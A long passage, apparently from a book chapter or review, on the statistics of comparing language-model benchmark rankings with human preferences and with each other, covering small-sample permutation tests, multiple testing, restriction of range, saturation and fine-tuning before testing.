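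Schaeffer and colleagues collected prompts covering common uses of a chatbot, from "How do I make minestrone soup?" to requests for career advice. Raters saw each Llama model's conversation next to one from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and marked on a seven-point scale which they preferred and how strongly. At least three people rated each of the 11,291 single-turn and 2,081 multi-turn comparisons. Averaging the ratings within each kind of request gave each model 55 human scores, which measure how well it did against GPT-3.5. These comparisons are closer to real use than a stored test set is, although the raters judged prepared conversations rather than getting help with their own questions.

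The 160 benchmark scores come from far fewer than 160 separate benchmarks. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, supplies 57 of the scores, one per subject. Another eight come from a single task run at eight settings, and four come from scoring the same set of school mathematics problems in different ways.

Correlating every benchmark score with every human score gives 160 × 55 = 8,800 correlations, each computed over four models. Most were positive, and many were high. The commonsense test HellaSwag and several MMLU subjects, including nutrition and sociology, had among the highest average correlations. Other commonsense tests, such as COPA and SIQA, were near the bottom.

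Models with higher benchmark scores tended to do worse against GPT-3.5 in three categories: safety, conversations meant to provoke dishonest replies, and conversations meant to provoke harmful replies. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that more capable models may be easier to lead into bad behaviour, or that safety benchmarks may be poor. Two other categories, language assistance and open question answering, had little correlation with most benchmarks. The result for open question answering surprised them, because some of their benchmarks consist of it.

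### Twenty-four orderings

An exact permutation test calculates how often two unrelated rankings would correlate at least as strongly as the observed ones. It keeps the benchmark ranking fixed and computes its correlation with every possible downstream ranking of the same systems. The two-sided p-value is the share of those correlations that are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

Four systems can be ranked in only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so the whole calculation fits in a small table.

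| Spearman's rho | Orders that produce it |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 |
| Below 0 | 11 |

If the benchmark has nothing to do with human preference, the two rankings will still match perfectly one time in 24. They are perfectly reversed equally often, so the two-sided p-value of a perfect rho is 2/24, or 0.083. This is above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so no rho over four systems can be statistically significant. A rho of 0.8 or more, which most readers would call strong, occurs by chance one time in six.

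Five systems can be ranked in 120 orders, so perfect agreement has a p-value of 2/120, or 0.017. Swapping two neighbours lowers rho to 0.9 and raises the p-value to 0.083, so a five-system study reaches significance only if the rankings match exactly. Ten systems have 3,628,800 possible orders. For much larger sets, people sample thousands of orders at random instead of listing them all.

Schaeffer and colleagues mostly reported Pearson's r, which is calculated from the scores themselves and so isn't limited to a few possible values, but it is no more reliable here. If two sets of scores for exactly four systems are unrelated and normally distributed, every value of r between −1 and 1 is equally likely. A quarter of such correlations therefore exceed 0.5, and one in twenty exceeds 0.9.

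Noise in the benchmark scores makes it even harder to say which benchmark best predicts human preferences. Some MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so noise could swap two of the four models, and swapping two adjacent models lowers rho from 1 to 0.8. A higher rho for Nutrition than for another subject is therefore weak evidence that Nutrition is the better predictor.

### Testing 8,800 pairs at once

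A result that is unlikely in a single test can occur many times in thousands of tests. Four systems can be ranked in 24 ways, so among 8,800 pairs of unrelated rankings, on average about 367 would agree perfectly and another 367 would be perfectly reversed.

If a human category were compared with 160 unrelated benchmarks, about 53 of them would have a rho of at least 0.8 in size with it by chance. Chance could therefore explain why every category correlated, positively or negatively, with at least some benchmarks, which Schaeffer and colleagues took as a sign that benchmarks might predict human ratings.

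The simplest correction for multiple testing, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 8,800 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.0000057. With fewer than nine systems, even perfect agreement between rankings can't produce a p-value that low.

Bonferroni's correction guards against a single false positive anywhere, which is stricter than most people need when screening benchmarks. False-discovery correction instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. In the usual version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, one sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

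$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the tolerated share, often 0.05. The $k$ smallest p-values then count as discoveries. Take five tests with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. Bonferroni's correction would keep only the first.

With only four systems, neither correction would yield any discoveries, even if all 8,800 pairs agreed perfectly. The smallest possible p-value for rho is 0.083, and the limit in the formula never exceeds $q$.

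The 8,800 correlations are also far from independent. If most benchmarks rank the four models from smallest to largest, and people rank them the other way in some category, that category will correlate negatively with nearly all of those benchmarks. The negative result for safety therefore largely reflects how people ranked four models in that category, rather than well over a hundred separate findings.

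### Size as a common cause

So many of the correlations were positive that chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern. More likely, larger Llama 2 models do better on most benchmarks and people also prefer their replies. Size would then raise both scores, so the two would correlate even if the benchmark measured nothing that matters to people.

Schaeffer and colleagues chose Llama 2 because its models differ mainly in size. Chiu and colleagues' word vectors similarly differed only in window size. This simplifies the comparison, but a buyer choosing among these four models could skip the benchmarks and take the largest. When a benchmark ranks the models exactly by size, the statistical controls for size used in later studies can't help, because they leave no differences in rank to compare.

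One way to avoid the problem is to compare models of the same size. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten AI agents each train the same 30-billion-parameter base model into a chatbot. Visitors to a conference and a website then put questions to two anonymous models at a time and voted for the better answer. Across the ten chatbots, overall benchmark progress had a rho of 0.73 with the human ratings, which differences in size can't explain.

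Answer length might explain the agreement between the benchmarks and the human ratings. Length had a rho of 0.78 with the ratings, slightly higher than the benchmarks had, and the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. After a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, the benchmarks' rho was still 0.72, so length doesn't seem to explain all of the agreement.

Correlations with the ratings varied widely across benchmarks. WildBench, on which a language model grades chat answers, had a rho of 0.95, while two mathematics competitions had rhos of 0.10 and −0.30. Huang and colleagues note that with ten models a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. That threshold applies to a single test, and they tested 20 benchmarks. WildBench's correlation would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, but that of the science benchmark GPQA,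 at 0.77, would not.

### Three dimensions from four models

Schaeffer and colleagues also used singular value decomposition to look for structure in their table of 8,800 correlations. This method breaks a table into the smallest number of simple patterns that add up to it, one for each non-zero singular value. They found three patterns, which they interpreted as a general ability and subtler dimensions, one of them related to safety.

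Any four models would have given at most three patterns in the table of correlations between benchmarks and human categories. Pearson's r uses the difference between each of a benchmark's four scores and their average. These differences add up to zero, so any three determine the fourth. Only three independent numbers therefore describe each benchmark or human category, which sets the limit of three patterns. Random scores would also have produced three.

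The same limit of three applies to Spearman's rho, which is Pearson's r computed on ranks. It doesn't apply to Kendall's tau, which compares pairs of models. Four models make six pairs, and the Kendall table had four non-zero singular values. The number of non-zero singular values depends on the number of models and the choice of correlation, and it doesn't measure how many abilities the models have.

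### Predicting the model left out

In the second half of the study, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to predict human scores from benchmark scores. For each human category, they fitted a linear regression to three of the models, used it to predict the fourth model's score, and repeated this until they had left out each model once. Most predictions were close to the actual scores.

Each regression used about 150 benchmark scores as inputs but was fitted to only three models. With that many inputs, countless sets of weights fit the three models exactly, and the data can't determine which set is right. Such regressions do sometimes predict new cases well, so the attempt was reasonable. But predicting the 13-billion-parameter model from smaller and larger models in the same family mostly requires finding a value between theirs, and a regression on size alone might do that just as well.

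The plots of predicted against actual scores also combine many categories. If scores vary more between categories than between the four models, predicting each model's score in a category as the average of the other three models' scores would also put most points near the line. Points near the line don't show that the predictions rank the models correctly, which is what a buyer needs.

Schaeffer and colleagues warned against over-interpreting the predictions because the sample was small and they had assumed linearity. They also declined to draw strong conclusions about which benchmarks mattered most in the regressions. They were less cautious in the abstract, where they called benchmarks "surprisingly reliable predictors of human preferences".

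This kind of prediction may need a lot of data. In a later paper, *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) started with results for 4,576 models on a public leaderboard. No one has human ratings for that many models, so they simulated preferences with reward models, which are trained to imitate judgements of replies made by people or another model. Among models with at least 30 billion parameters, the plain benchmark average had a rho of only 0.33 with simulated helpfulness ratings. Weighting each question separately, using weights learned from the smaller models' results, raised rho to 0.71.

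The learning used around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Gutierrez and colleagues also found groups of 20 or fewer models that worked about as well, but they did so by trying many groups and keeping the best, so we can't tell from this result which 20 to choose in advance. With a different reward model for helpfulness, the plain average had a rho of 0.05 and the reweighted average had a rho of 0.39. How well benchmarks predict preferences therefore depends a good deal on whose preferences they are, or in this case on which reward model is used to represent them.

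### Intervals for rho and tau

A p-value only addresses whether a correlation could be zero. Someone choosing a system also wants to know how large it might be, which calls for a confidence interval. Correlations can't go above 1, so their errors are lopsided near the top of the scale. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale to make the errors roughly symmetrical:

$$z = \operatorname{artanh}(\rho) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z \approx \frac{1.03}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

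A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of $z$, and the hyperbolic tangent converts both ends back to correlations. If ten systems give a rho of 0.6, $z$ is 0.693 and its standard error is 1.03/√7, or 0.389. The interval for $z$ runs from −0.070 to 1.456, which corresponds to correlations from −0.07 to 0.90.

Kendall's tau has a simple formula for how far it strays from zero when two rankings are unrelated. Its standard deviation is then

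$$\sigma_\tau = \sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

The table gives both quantities for four sample sizes.

| Systems | 95% interval for an observed rho of 0.6 | Standard deviation of tau for unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.63 to 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 10 | −0.07 to 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 23 | 0.24 to 0.82 | 0.15 |
| 53 | 0.39 to 0.75 | 0.09 |

With five systems, a rho of 0.6 is compatible with almost any true correlation. Even with 23 systems, the benchmark could be a weak predictor or a very good one. The last column is easier to understand in terms of pairs of systems. With ten systems, two standard deviations of tau are about 0.5, so a benchmark with no predictive value could plausibly order up to three quarters of the pairs correctly by chance. With 23 systems, the figure is about 65%.

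An observed tau also needs an interval, which the same transformation gives, with a standard error of about 0.66/√(n−4). A tau of 0.4 over 23 systems has an interval from 0.13 to 0.62.

These formulas are approximations. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* uses a variance of $(1+0.5r^2)/(n-3)$ for $z$, which gives slightly wider intervals when the correlation is strong. For ten systems and a correlation of 0.6, the interval becomes −0.11 to 0.90. The difference is small compared with the width of either interval.

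The transformation fails for a perfect correlation because $z$ is infinite. A bootstrap over systems also fails. It redraws the systems with replacement many times and recomputes the correlation each time. If the correlation across four systems is perfect, it is also perfect in every redrawn set with at least two different systems, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty. The permutation test still works for a perfect correlation.

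All of these methods treat the systems as independent. When several systems come from one family, the permutation test can give a p-value that is too small, and the intervals are usually too narrow.

### Five models and fifteen models in 2026

Small samples are still common, partly because few models have published scores on every benchmark a researcher wants to compare. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of dialogue games in which models describe words, negotiate or find their way around a map. They compared its English ranking of five leading models with four others. Kendall's tau was 0.60 with LMArena, where people choose between anonymous replies, 0.40 with GPQA, 0.20 with the exam-style benchmark HLE and 0.00 with BrowseComp, a test of searching the web.

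They called these figures "descriptive rather than significant", and the permutation test supports this. The two-sided p-value for a tau of 0.60 over five systems is 0.23, and the p-values for the other three taus are higher. Five models make ten pairs, so the four taus correspond to eight, seven, six and five pairs that both rankings put in the same order.

Hakimov and colleagues nonetheless considered the sequence meaningful, because agreement fell as the other benchmark became less like conversation. But each step is based on only one pair, which is weak evidence for a trend. They also reported that much of the disagreement came from one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, which ranked third of the five in the games but 91st on LMArena.

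In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine automated tests of persuasiveness on the same fifteen models to see whether the tests ranked them similarly. Earlier work on benchmark agreement had recommended using at least ten models. They chose the number of models with statistical precision in mind, calculating that with fifteen, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. They judged this precise enough to tell strong agreement from little or none.

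That is a fair description of what we can conclude from fifteen models, but it leaves a wide range of intermediate correlations uncertain. An observed rho of 0.6 would have an interval from 0.11 to 0.86. The average rho between the eight tests they considered reliable was 0.25, with an interval over models from 0.00 to 0.50. This interval is wide even though the average covers 28 pairs of tests, because all 28 correlations use the same fifteen models.

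Dementaviciute and colleagues also tried to explain why some tests agreed better than others. They grouped the eight tests in eighteen ways, for instance by whether the task called for honest argument or manipulation, and compared agreement within groups to agreement between groups. The honest-or-manipulative grouping had a permutation p-value of 0.036, but with eighteen groupings, at least one is likely to look significant by chance.

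They corrected for this with the Westfall–Young procedure, which applies each random shuffle to all eighteen groupings at once and measures how often the best shuffled result beats the observed one. Using the same shuffle for every grouping accounts for their overlap. The p-value rose to 0.39, and no grouping remained significant.

Here too, general capability accounted for some of the correlation between rankings. Dementaviciute and colleagues measured it with two standard benchmarks and removed the part of each persuasion ranking that it predicted. The average rho fell from 0.25 to 0.15. Between two of the tests, one about eating less meat and the other about accepting a subjective claim, it fell from 0.56 to −0.01, so those two rankings had correlated because both reflected general capability.

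## How far language-model benchmarks agree with each other

The creators of a new benchmark seldom know whether its ranking predicts performance on any downstream task, because nobody has used it yet. But they can get scores for dozens of models on older benchmarks, so they usually run the same models on the new benchmark and correlate the two sets of results. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) call this benchmark agreement testing in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*. They found that the same two benchmarks can appear to agree closely or poorly, depending on choices that researchers often make without giving a reason.

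Benchmark creators hope for different levels of agreement with existing benchmarks. Some want high agreement with a trusted benchmark, as evidence that theirs measures similar abilities. Some have built a cheaper version of an existing benchmark and need to show that it ranks models the same way. Others say that their benchmark measures something new, so they hope for low agreement.

*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) introduced a benchmark in which models put pieces of text in order, fill gaps and predict continuations, and compared the resulting model ranking with users' votes on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). The highest correlation (rho) was 0.70. Ordering text and pleasing chatbot users are quite different tasks, so the correlation may only mean that strong models are good at both. Perlitz and colleagues warn against taking high agreement as proof that two benchmarks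 measure the same thing.

A new benchmark's agreement with an older one is at best indirect evidence that it predicts performance on a downstream task. By Cronbach and Meehl's rule, proof that the older benchmark predicts that performance applies to the new one only if the two correlate almost perfectly, and often there is no such proof. Chatbot Arena is a partial exception because its ranking comes from people's votes on answers to their own questions.

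### The reference, the sample and the measure

Perlitz and colleagues analysed over 40 benchmarks and more than 200 models, using results up to January 2024. Those models are all several generations old now, so the figures don't describe current systems, but the problems they illustrate are mostly statistical and persist.

Measured agreement depends partly on the choice of reference benchmark. AlpacaEval 2, on which a language model grades replies to instructions, had a Kendall's tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, another test of conversation. This means it ranked 91% of model pairs in the same order as Chatbot Arena, and 79% in the same order as MT-Bench. Both are reasonable references, and they had a tau of 0.87 with each other. Each figure comes from 20 randomly drawn models, which gives 95% intervals of about 0.68 to 0.90 for Chatbot Arena and 0.31 to 0.75 for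 MT-Bench, so part of the difference could be chance.

The Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages several tests, had a rank correlation (tau) of 0.81 with the exam-style benchmark MMLU but 0.36 with Chatbot Arena. MMLU is one of the tests in that average, so the higher figure partly compares MMLU with itself.

The number of models matters just as much. Perlitz and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of the models that two benchmarks shared and recomputed tau. With small subsets, the standard deviation of tau approached 0.25. The tau between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99. Larger subsets gave steadier results, partly because large subsets of a limited pool contain mostly the same models.

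Researchers also differ in which correlation they report and what they count as high. Perlitz and colleagues found one study that required 0.8 for both a rank correlation and a score correlation, and another that required 0.7 for a rank correlation alone. Pearson's r is usually higher than Kendall's tau on the same data. On the line Perlitz and colleagues fitted, r = 0.86τ + 0.21, the difference is 0.14 at a tau of 0.5 and 0.10 at 0.8. They put the difference at about 0.2, which matches their line only when tau is near zero.

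Some difference follows from the definitions. If two sets of scores are jointly normally distributed, then

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(r)$$

so an r of 0.7 corresponds to a tau of 0.49. Under the same assumption, reaching a tau of 0.8 takes an r of 0.95. A researcher who applies one threshold to both measures is asking for far more agreement from tau.

Even when rank correlations are high, the gaps between models can change a lot. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined benchmark scores into a single capability scale for 782 models and used it to estimate how fast AI prices were falling for a given level of quality. Dropping six benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data left the ranking almost unchanged (rho = 0.998). But under two of the three ways of handling measurement error, it roughly halved the estimated part of the price fall that came from better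 models.

### Agreement among similar models

The choice of which models to include matters most directly to buyers. Perlitz and colleagues compared randomly drawn models with sets of neighbours, such as the models ranked third to seventh. Benchmarks agreed less about the neighbours, and the difference was greatest in small sets. This is restriction of range again, and it can be severe even when the overall correlation is very high.

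Suppose twelve models come from four generations, and two benchmarks order them as follows, best first.

| Generation | Order on benchmark 1 | Order on benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest | A, B, C | C, B, A |
| Second newest | D, E, F | F, E, D |
| Third newest | G, H, I | I, H, G |
| Oldest | J, K, L | L, K, J |

Both benchmarks rank every model above all models from earlier generations, so they agree on 54 of the 66 pairs. Spearman's rho is 0.89 and Kendall's tau is 0.64, which many researchers would report as good agreement. But within each generation the two rankings are exactly opposite, and both correlations are −1. Someone using benchmark 1 to choose among the three newest models would pick A, which benchmark 2 ranks last of the three.

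Real benchmarks seldom reverse each other so neatly. A more typical case is two benchmarks that have a straight-line relationship with the same amount of scatter everywhere. If their correlation over all models is $r$, and someone then keeps only models whose scores on one benchmark have a fraction $u$ of the original standard deviation, the correlation becomes

$$r_u = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

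A correlation of 0.9 between two benchmarks falls to 0.72 when the spread of scores halves, and to 0.46 when it shrinks to a quarter. The differences between models get smaller while the scatter stays the same size, so the scatter has a growing effect on how the models rank.

In an appendix, Perlitz and colleagues split the models by strength. Average tau was just under 0.5 among the weakest models, below 0.2 among the middle group and around 0.3 among the strongest. A tau of 0.3 means that two benchmarks rank about 65% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated benchmarks. They also say that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three models. They draw no firm conclusion from the differences between the groups, partly because the weakest models' scores were more spread out, which made those models easier to rank.

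These lower figures are the relevant ones for buyers choosing among similar models, because a high correlation over the full range mostly reflects comparisons they will never make. When two benchmarks rank the top models differently because they measure different abilities, the one closer to the buyer's job may still be an excellent guide, but neither will help much if the disagreement comes from noisy scores.

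### Saturated benchmarks

Saturation has the same effect as restricting the range. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the maximum. Their scores are then so close that noise accounts for much of the ranking, even though the models may still differ a great deal on harder tasks.

Noise in the scores limits how well two benchmarks can agree. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between models. On average, the correlation between two benchmarks can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Take a test of 500 questions on which the models' true accuracies average 96%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The random choice of questions adds an error of about 0.9 points to each score, so the reliability is 0.25. The test's expected correlation with a second benchmark is then at most 0.50,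 even if the second benchmark has no noise. If the same models' true accuracies averaged 60% on a harder test of the same length, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the limit would be 0.92.

Reported scores from 2025 and 2026 were closer together on an easier benchmark than on a harder one. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the middle 80% of scores covered 14 points, and the average, weighted toward stronger models, was about 92%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, the middle 80% covered 30 points and the weighted average was about 38%.

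Only ten of the 117 models had a GSM8K score, compared with 56 for Humanity's Last Exam. Developers of leading models have also stopped reporting scores on other old benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. This makes agreement harder to test, because a researcher who compares a new benchmark with MMLU has to use models that have both scores. Those are increasingly older models, and adding older models to a comparison tends to raise the correlation.

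When models' scores are close together, small differences can change their rankings a lot. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 language models as judges of other models' answers. The judges' scores spanned 13.5 points on MT-Bench and 60.4 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 19th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from 16th to fifth. The rankings also differed because MT-Bench tests whether a judge shares people's preferences, while JudgeBench tests whether it can recognise a correct answer.

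Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common saturation is. For each of 60 benchmarks they took the gap between the best and fifth-best model and divided it by its standard error, giving a ratio $R$. Their saturation index is

$$S = e^{-R^2}$$

which is 1 when the two models tie and close to 0 when they are far apart. By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, meaning that they scored at least 0.7.

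That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To keep a few very large test sets from dominating, they replaced the number of questions with its square root, so a test of 10,000 questions counts as one of 100. If the best model on such a test scores 95% and the fifth-best 93.5%, the gap is more than four standard errors when calculated from all 10,000 questions, so the two models are easy to tell apart. Yet the test's index is still 0.81, or highly saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (rho 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation category.

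Akhtar and colleagues found that older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. The effect of test size is partly built into their saturation index, because its standard error depends on the number of questions. They also found that keeping test questions private did not protect against saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to be conclusive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A buyer may therefore learn little from a benchmark's agreement with others at its launch about how well it ranks the leading models two years later.

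### Recommendations that reduce the spread

Perlitz and colleagues made four recommendations for agreement testing:

- **Combine several references.** Average each model's win rate over all suitable benchmarks and compare the new benchmark with that average.
- **Use at least ten models.** Draw them at random from the whole range of available models, including different sizes and designs.
- **Set a relative threshold.** Find out how well existing benchmarks agree with the same reference, and count the new one as agreeing unless it falls more than one standard deviation below their average.
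- **Report several ranges.** Give results for sets of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models as well as the overall figure.

They tested how much their advice on references, models and the correlation measure reduced the variation in results.

| Practice | Standard deviation of the agreement scores |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary choices | 0.31 |
| Combined reference only | 0.23 |
| Recommended correlation measure only | 0.23 |
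| Recommended choice of models only | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.10 |

A fall from 0.31 to 0.10 means that two researchers who test the same benchmark should get much closer results, though not necessarily results that better predict performance on a job. Using the same correlation measure, for instance, makes results more consistent whichever measure researchers choose. Averaging several references cancels out their individual quirks but keeps any fault they share, such as a bias towards long answers.

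Drawing models at random from the whole range could even make the test less useful to a buyer. The correlation is steadier and usually higher because the sample includes many easy comparisons between strong and weak models. Reporting results for models close together in the ranking, as advised, corrects for this, but only if people look at those results instead of the overall correlation.

The relative threshold has a different weakness. If agreement scores are normally distributed, about 84% of existing benchmarks will pass, no matter how low agreement is overall. For example, if the average tau is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.1, a new benchmark with a tau of 0.25 would count as agreeing with the reference.

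Perlitz and colleagues also released BenchBench, a software package that carries out their procedure. Its leaderboard ranks benchmarks by how well they agree with a combined reference, so a benchmark that tests an important task the others neglect could rank near the bottom. The researchers acknowledge that agreement testing can show that such a benchmark differs from the others, but not that it is valid for its own purpose.

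### Agreement among more recent models

Epoch AI has published correlations between 15 benchmarks, using models as recent as Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025. The median correlation (rho) over all 105 pairs is 0.73. When it grouped the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. Benchmarks in the same category therefore tend to agree only a little more than benchmarks in different ones. Some pairs share only five models, so individual correlations are very uncertain, although the overall median should be more stable.

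Epoch AI warns that a wide spread of release dates inflates some of the figures. Results on METR's Time Horizons, which measures how long a task models can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could much more easily differ from another benchmark's. The median of 0.73 combines comparisons over long and short periods, so it is a poor estimate of how well benchmarks agree on the models on sale at any one time.

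*One Capability or Many?* used a more complete set of scores from July 2026, with 96 model configurations that all had results on the same twelve benchmarks. Some configurations were the same model at different reasoning settings, so there were fewer than 96 independent systems. The mean rho between benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair correlated positively. Benchmarks that imitate paid work correlated with academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. A single general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and removing the trend with release date lowered this to 59.6%. The paper also cites a study by Kearns (2026) of an earlier leaderboard, where adjusting for model size cut the mean correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Release date and model size therefore explain only part of the agreement.

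Comparing only models from the same period better reflects the choice a buyer faces. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) did this for four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The mean Pearson correlation between benchmarks was 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 among seven from the following six months, and 0.43 among four released after that. Krakauer suggests that newer reasoning models had become more specialised, but adds that four models are too few to confirm it. Saturation is another possible cause, since leading models had little room left to improve on these benchmarks.

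Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, included agreement in a score for benchmark quality. They ran 11 open models from four families on 15 benchmarks and averaged each benchmark's tau with the four others in its subject area. Thirteen of the 15 averages were between 0.70 and 0.79. The models ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, so many pairs were easy to rank. With 11 models, a single tau of 0.75 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.90, so the differences among those thirteen mean very little.

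AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had the lowest agreement, at 0.52. It has only 30 questions, so noise alone could account for much of the disagreement. Yet it received the highest overall quality score of the 15 benchmarks. The overall score also rises when results are widely spread, and falls when a smaller model correctly answers questions that a larger one from the same family gets wrong. Such reversals are rare on AIME because the small models solve hardly any of the questions. A benchmark can therefore score highly partly because it is too hard for most of the models tested.

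Qian and colleagues acknowledge that judging benchmarks by other benchmarks is circular. They tried to limit the problem by averaging over widely used benchmarks and adding the two measures that need no reference. They also used their measures to select 35% of the questions, which ranked the models almost as the full benchmarks did, with a tau of 0.93. Selecting the same share at random preserved the ranking about as well, with a tau of 0.91, but separated the models less clearly.

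How well benchmark rankings predict performance on other tasks depends partly on why benchmarks agree. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. Models may have a single underlying ability that improves their performance on everything, in which case rankings should carry over to tasks that no benchmark covers. Or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all, in which case rankings would carry over only to the kinds of work that developers had trained for.

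Epoch AI found weak evidence for the second possibility. One general dimension captured about half the variation in its scores, and a weaker one, of borderline significance, separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Claude models did relatively well on tasks that involve operating software and relatively badly on vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding. Epoch AI suggests testing whether a benchmark of an unusual skill also correlates with general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual for those models.

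## Fine-tuning every model before comparing them

One language model can outscore another because it is more capable, or because it had more practice with that kind of question during training. Researchers seldom had to separate these explanations in the 2010s, because they usually trained every system on the same examples before testing it. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) revived this approach for 61 released models, fine-tuning (further training) each one on the same examples. Rankings from different benchmarks then agreed much more closely. But much of that agreement comes from comparing large models with small ones, and it mainly helps people who plan to fine-tune the model they choose.

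### When every system had the same training data

SQuAD, one of the most popular question-answering tests in the late 2010s, has about 88,000 training questions on Wikipedia passages. Each answer is a phrase from the passage. Researchers developed so many methods on SQuAD that their improvements might not have worked anywhere else.

In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) compared 20 methods from 2016 to 2020, each consisting of a neural network design and a procedure for training it. They trained and tested every method separately on each of 32 benchmarks, so a method's SQuAD score came from a model trained on SQuAD, and its score on another benchmark came from a different model trained on that benchmark.

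They called the agreement between two benchmarks their concurrence:

$$\text{Concur}(B_1, B_2) = \operatorname{corr}_{a}\big(\text{Eval}(a, B_1),\ \text{Eval}(a, B_2)\big)$$

Here $\text{Eval}(a, B)$ is the score of method $a$ after training on benchmark $B$'s training questions, and the correlation is computed across the 20 methods. Liu and colleagues used Pearson's r and Kendall's tau, and counted a tau above 0.8 as high.

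| Benchmark | How it differs from SQuAD | Tau with SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| QAMR | Much shorter passages | 0.94 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that require combining several facts | 0.92 |
| NewsQA | News articles, with questions by people who saw only a summary | 0.87 |
| NaturalQuestions | Questions from search logs | 0.84 |
| DROP | Questions that require arithmetic or counting | 0.77 |

Ten of the 20 methods started from a model such as BERT that had already been trained on a large body of general text, and all ten beat the other ten on SQuAD. If a second benchmark also ranked those ten above the others but ordered the methods within each group at random, tau would still average about 0.53. The observed values are well above that, and Liu and colleagues also found high concurrence within each group.

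Even a benchmark made by stringing together facts from a database, without normal sentences, ranked the methods much as SQuAD did. The bAbI tasks, which are short computer-generated puzzles, did not, because most methods either solved nearly all of them or did no better than guessing. Training on 20,000 SQuAD examples gave almost the same ranking as training on all 88,000 (tau 0.94), but with 1,000 examples tau fell to 0.77.

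These results apply to methods, not to trained models. A model trained only on SQuAD does badly on other question-answering benchmarks, so someone in 2020 could have used the SQuAD ranking to choose a method to train for a new task, but not to choose a trained model to use unchanged.

### Training on the test task

Companies now release models already trained on their own mixtures of data, which they often keep secret. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) pointed out that these models have been trained to different degrees on the tasks in benchmarks. They use "training on the test task" for any training that draws on knowledge of those tasks. This differs from contamination, in which the test questions themselves get into the training data.

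Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training on the test task as cheating. Several developers have described training their models this way. Qwen's developers added examples of instructions and answers to their general training text. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures partly by checking benchmark results.

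To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which are models that developers have not yet tuned to follow instructions. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, using the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

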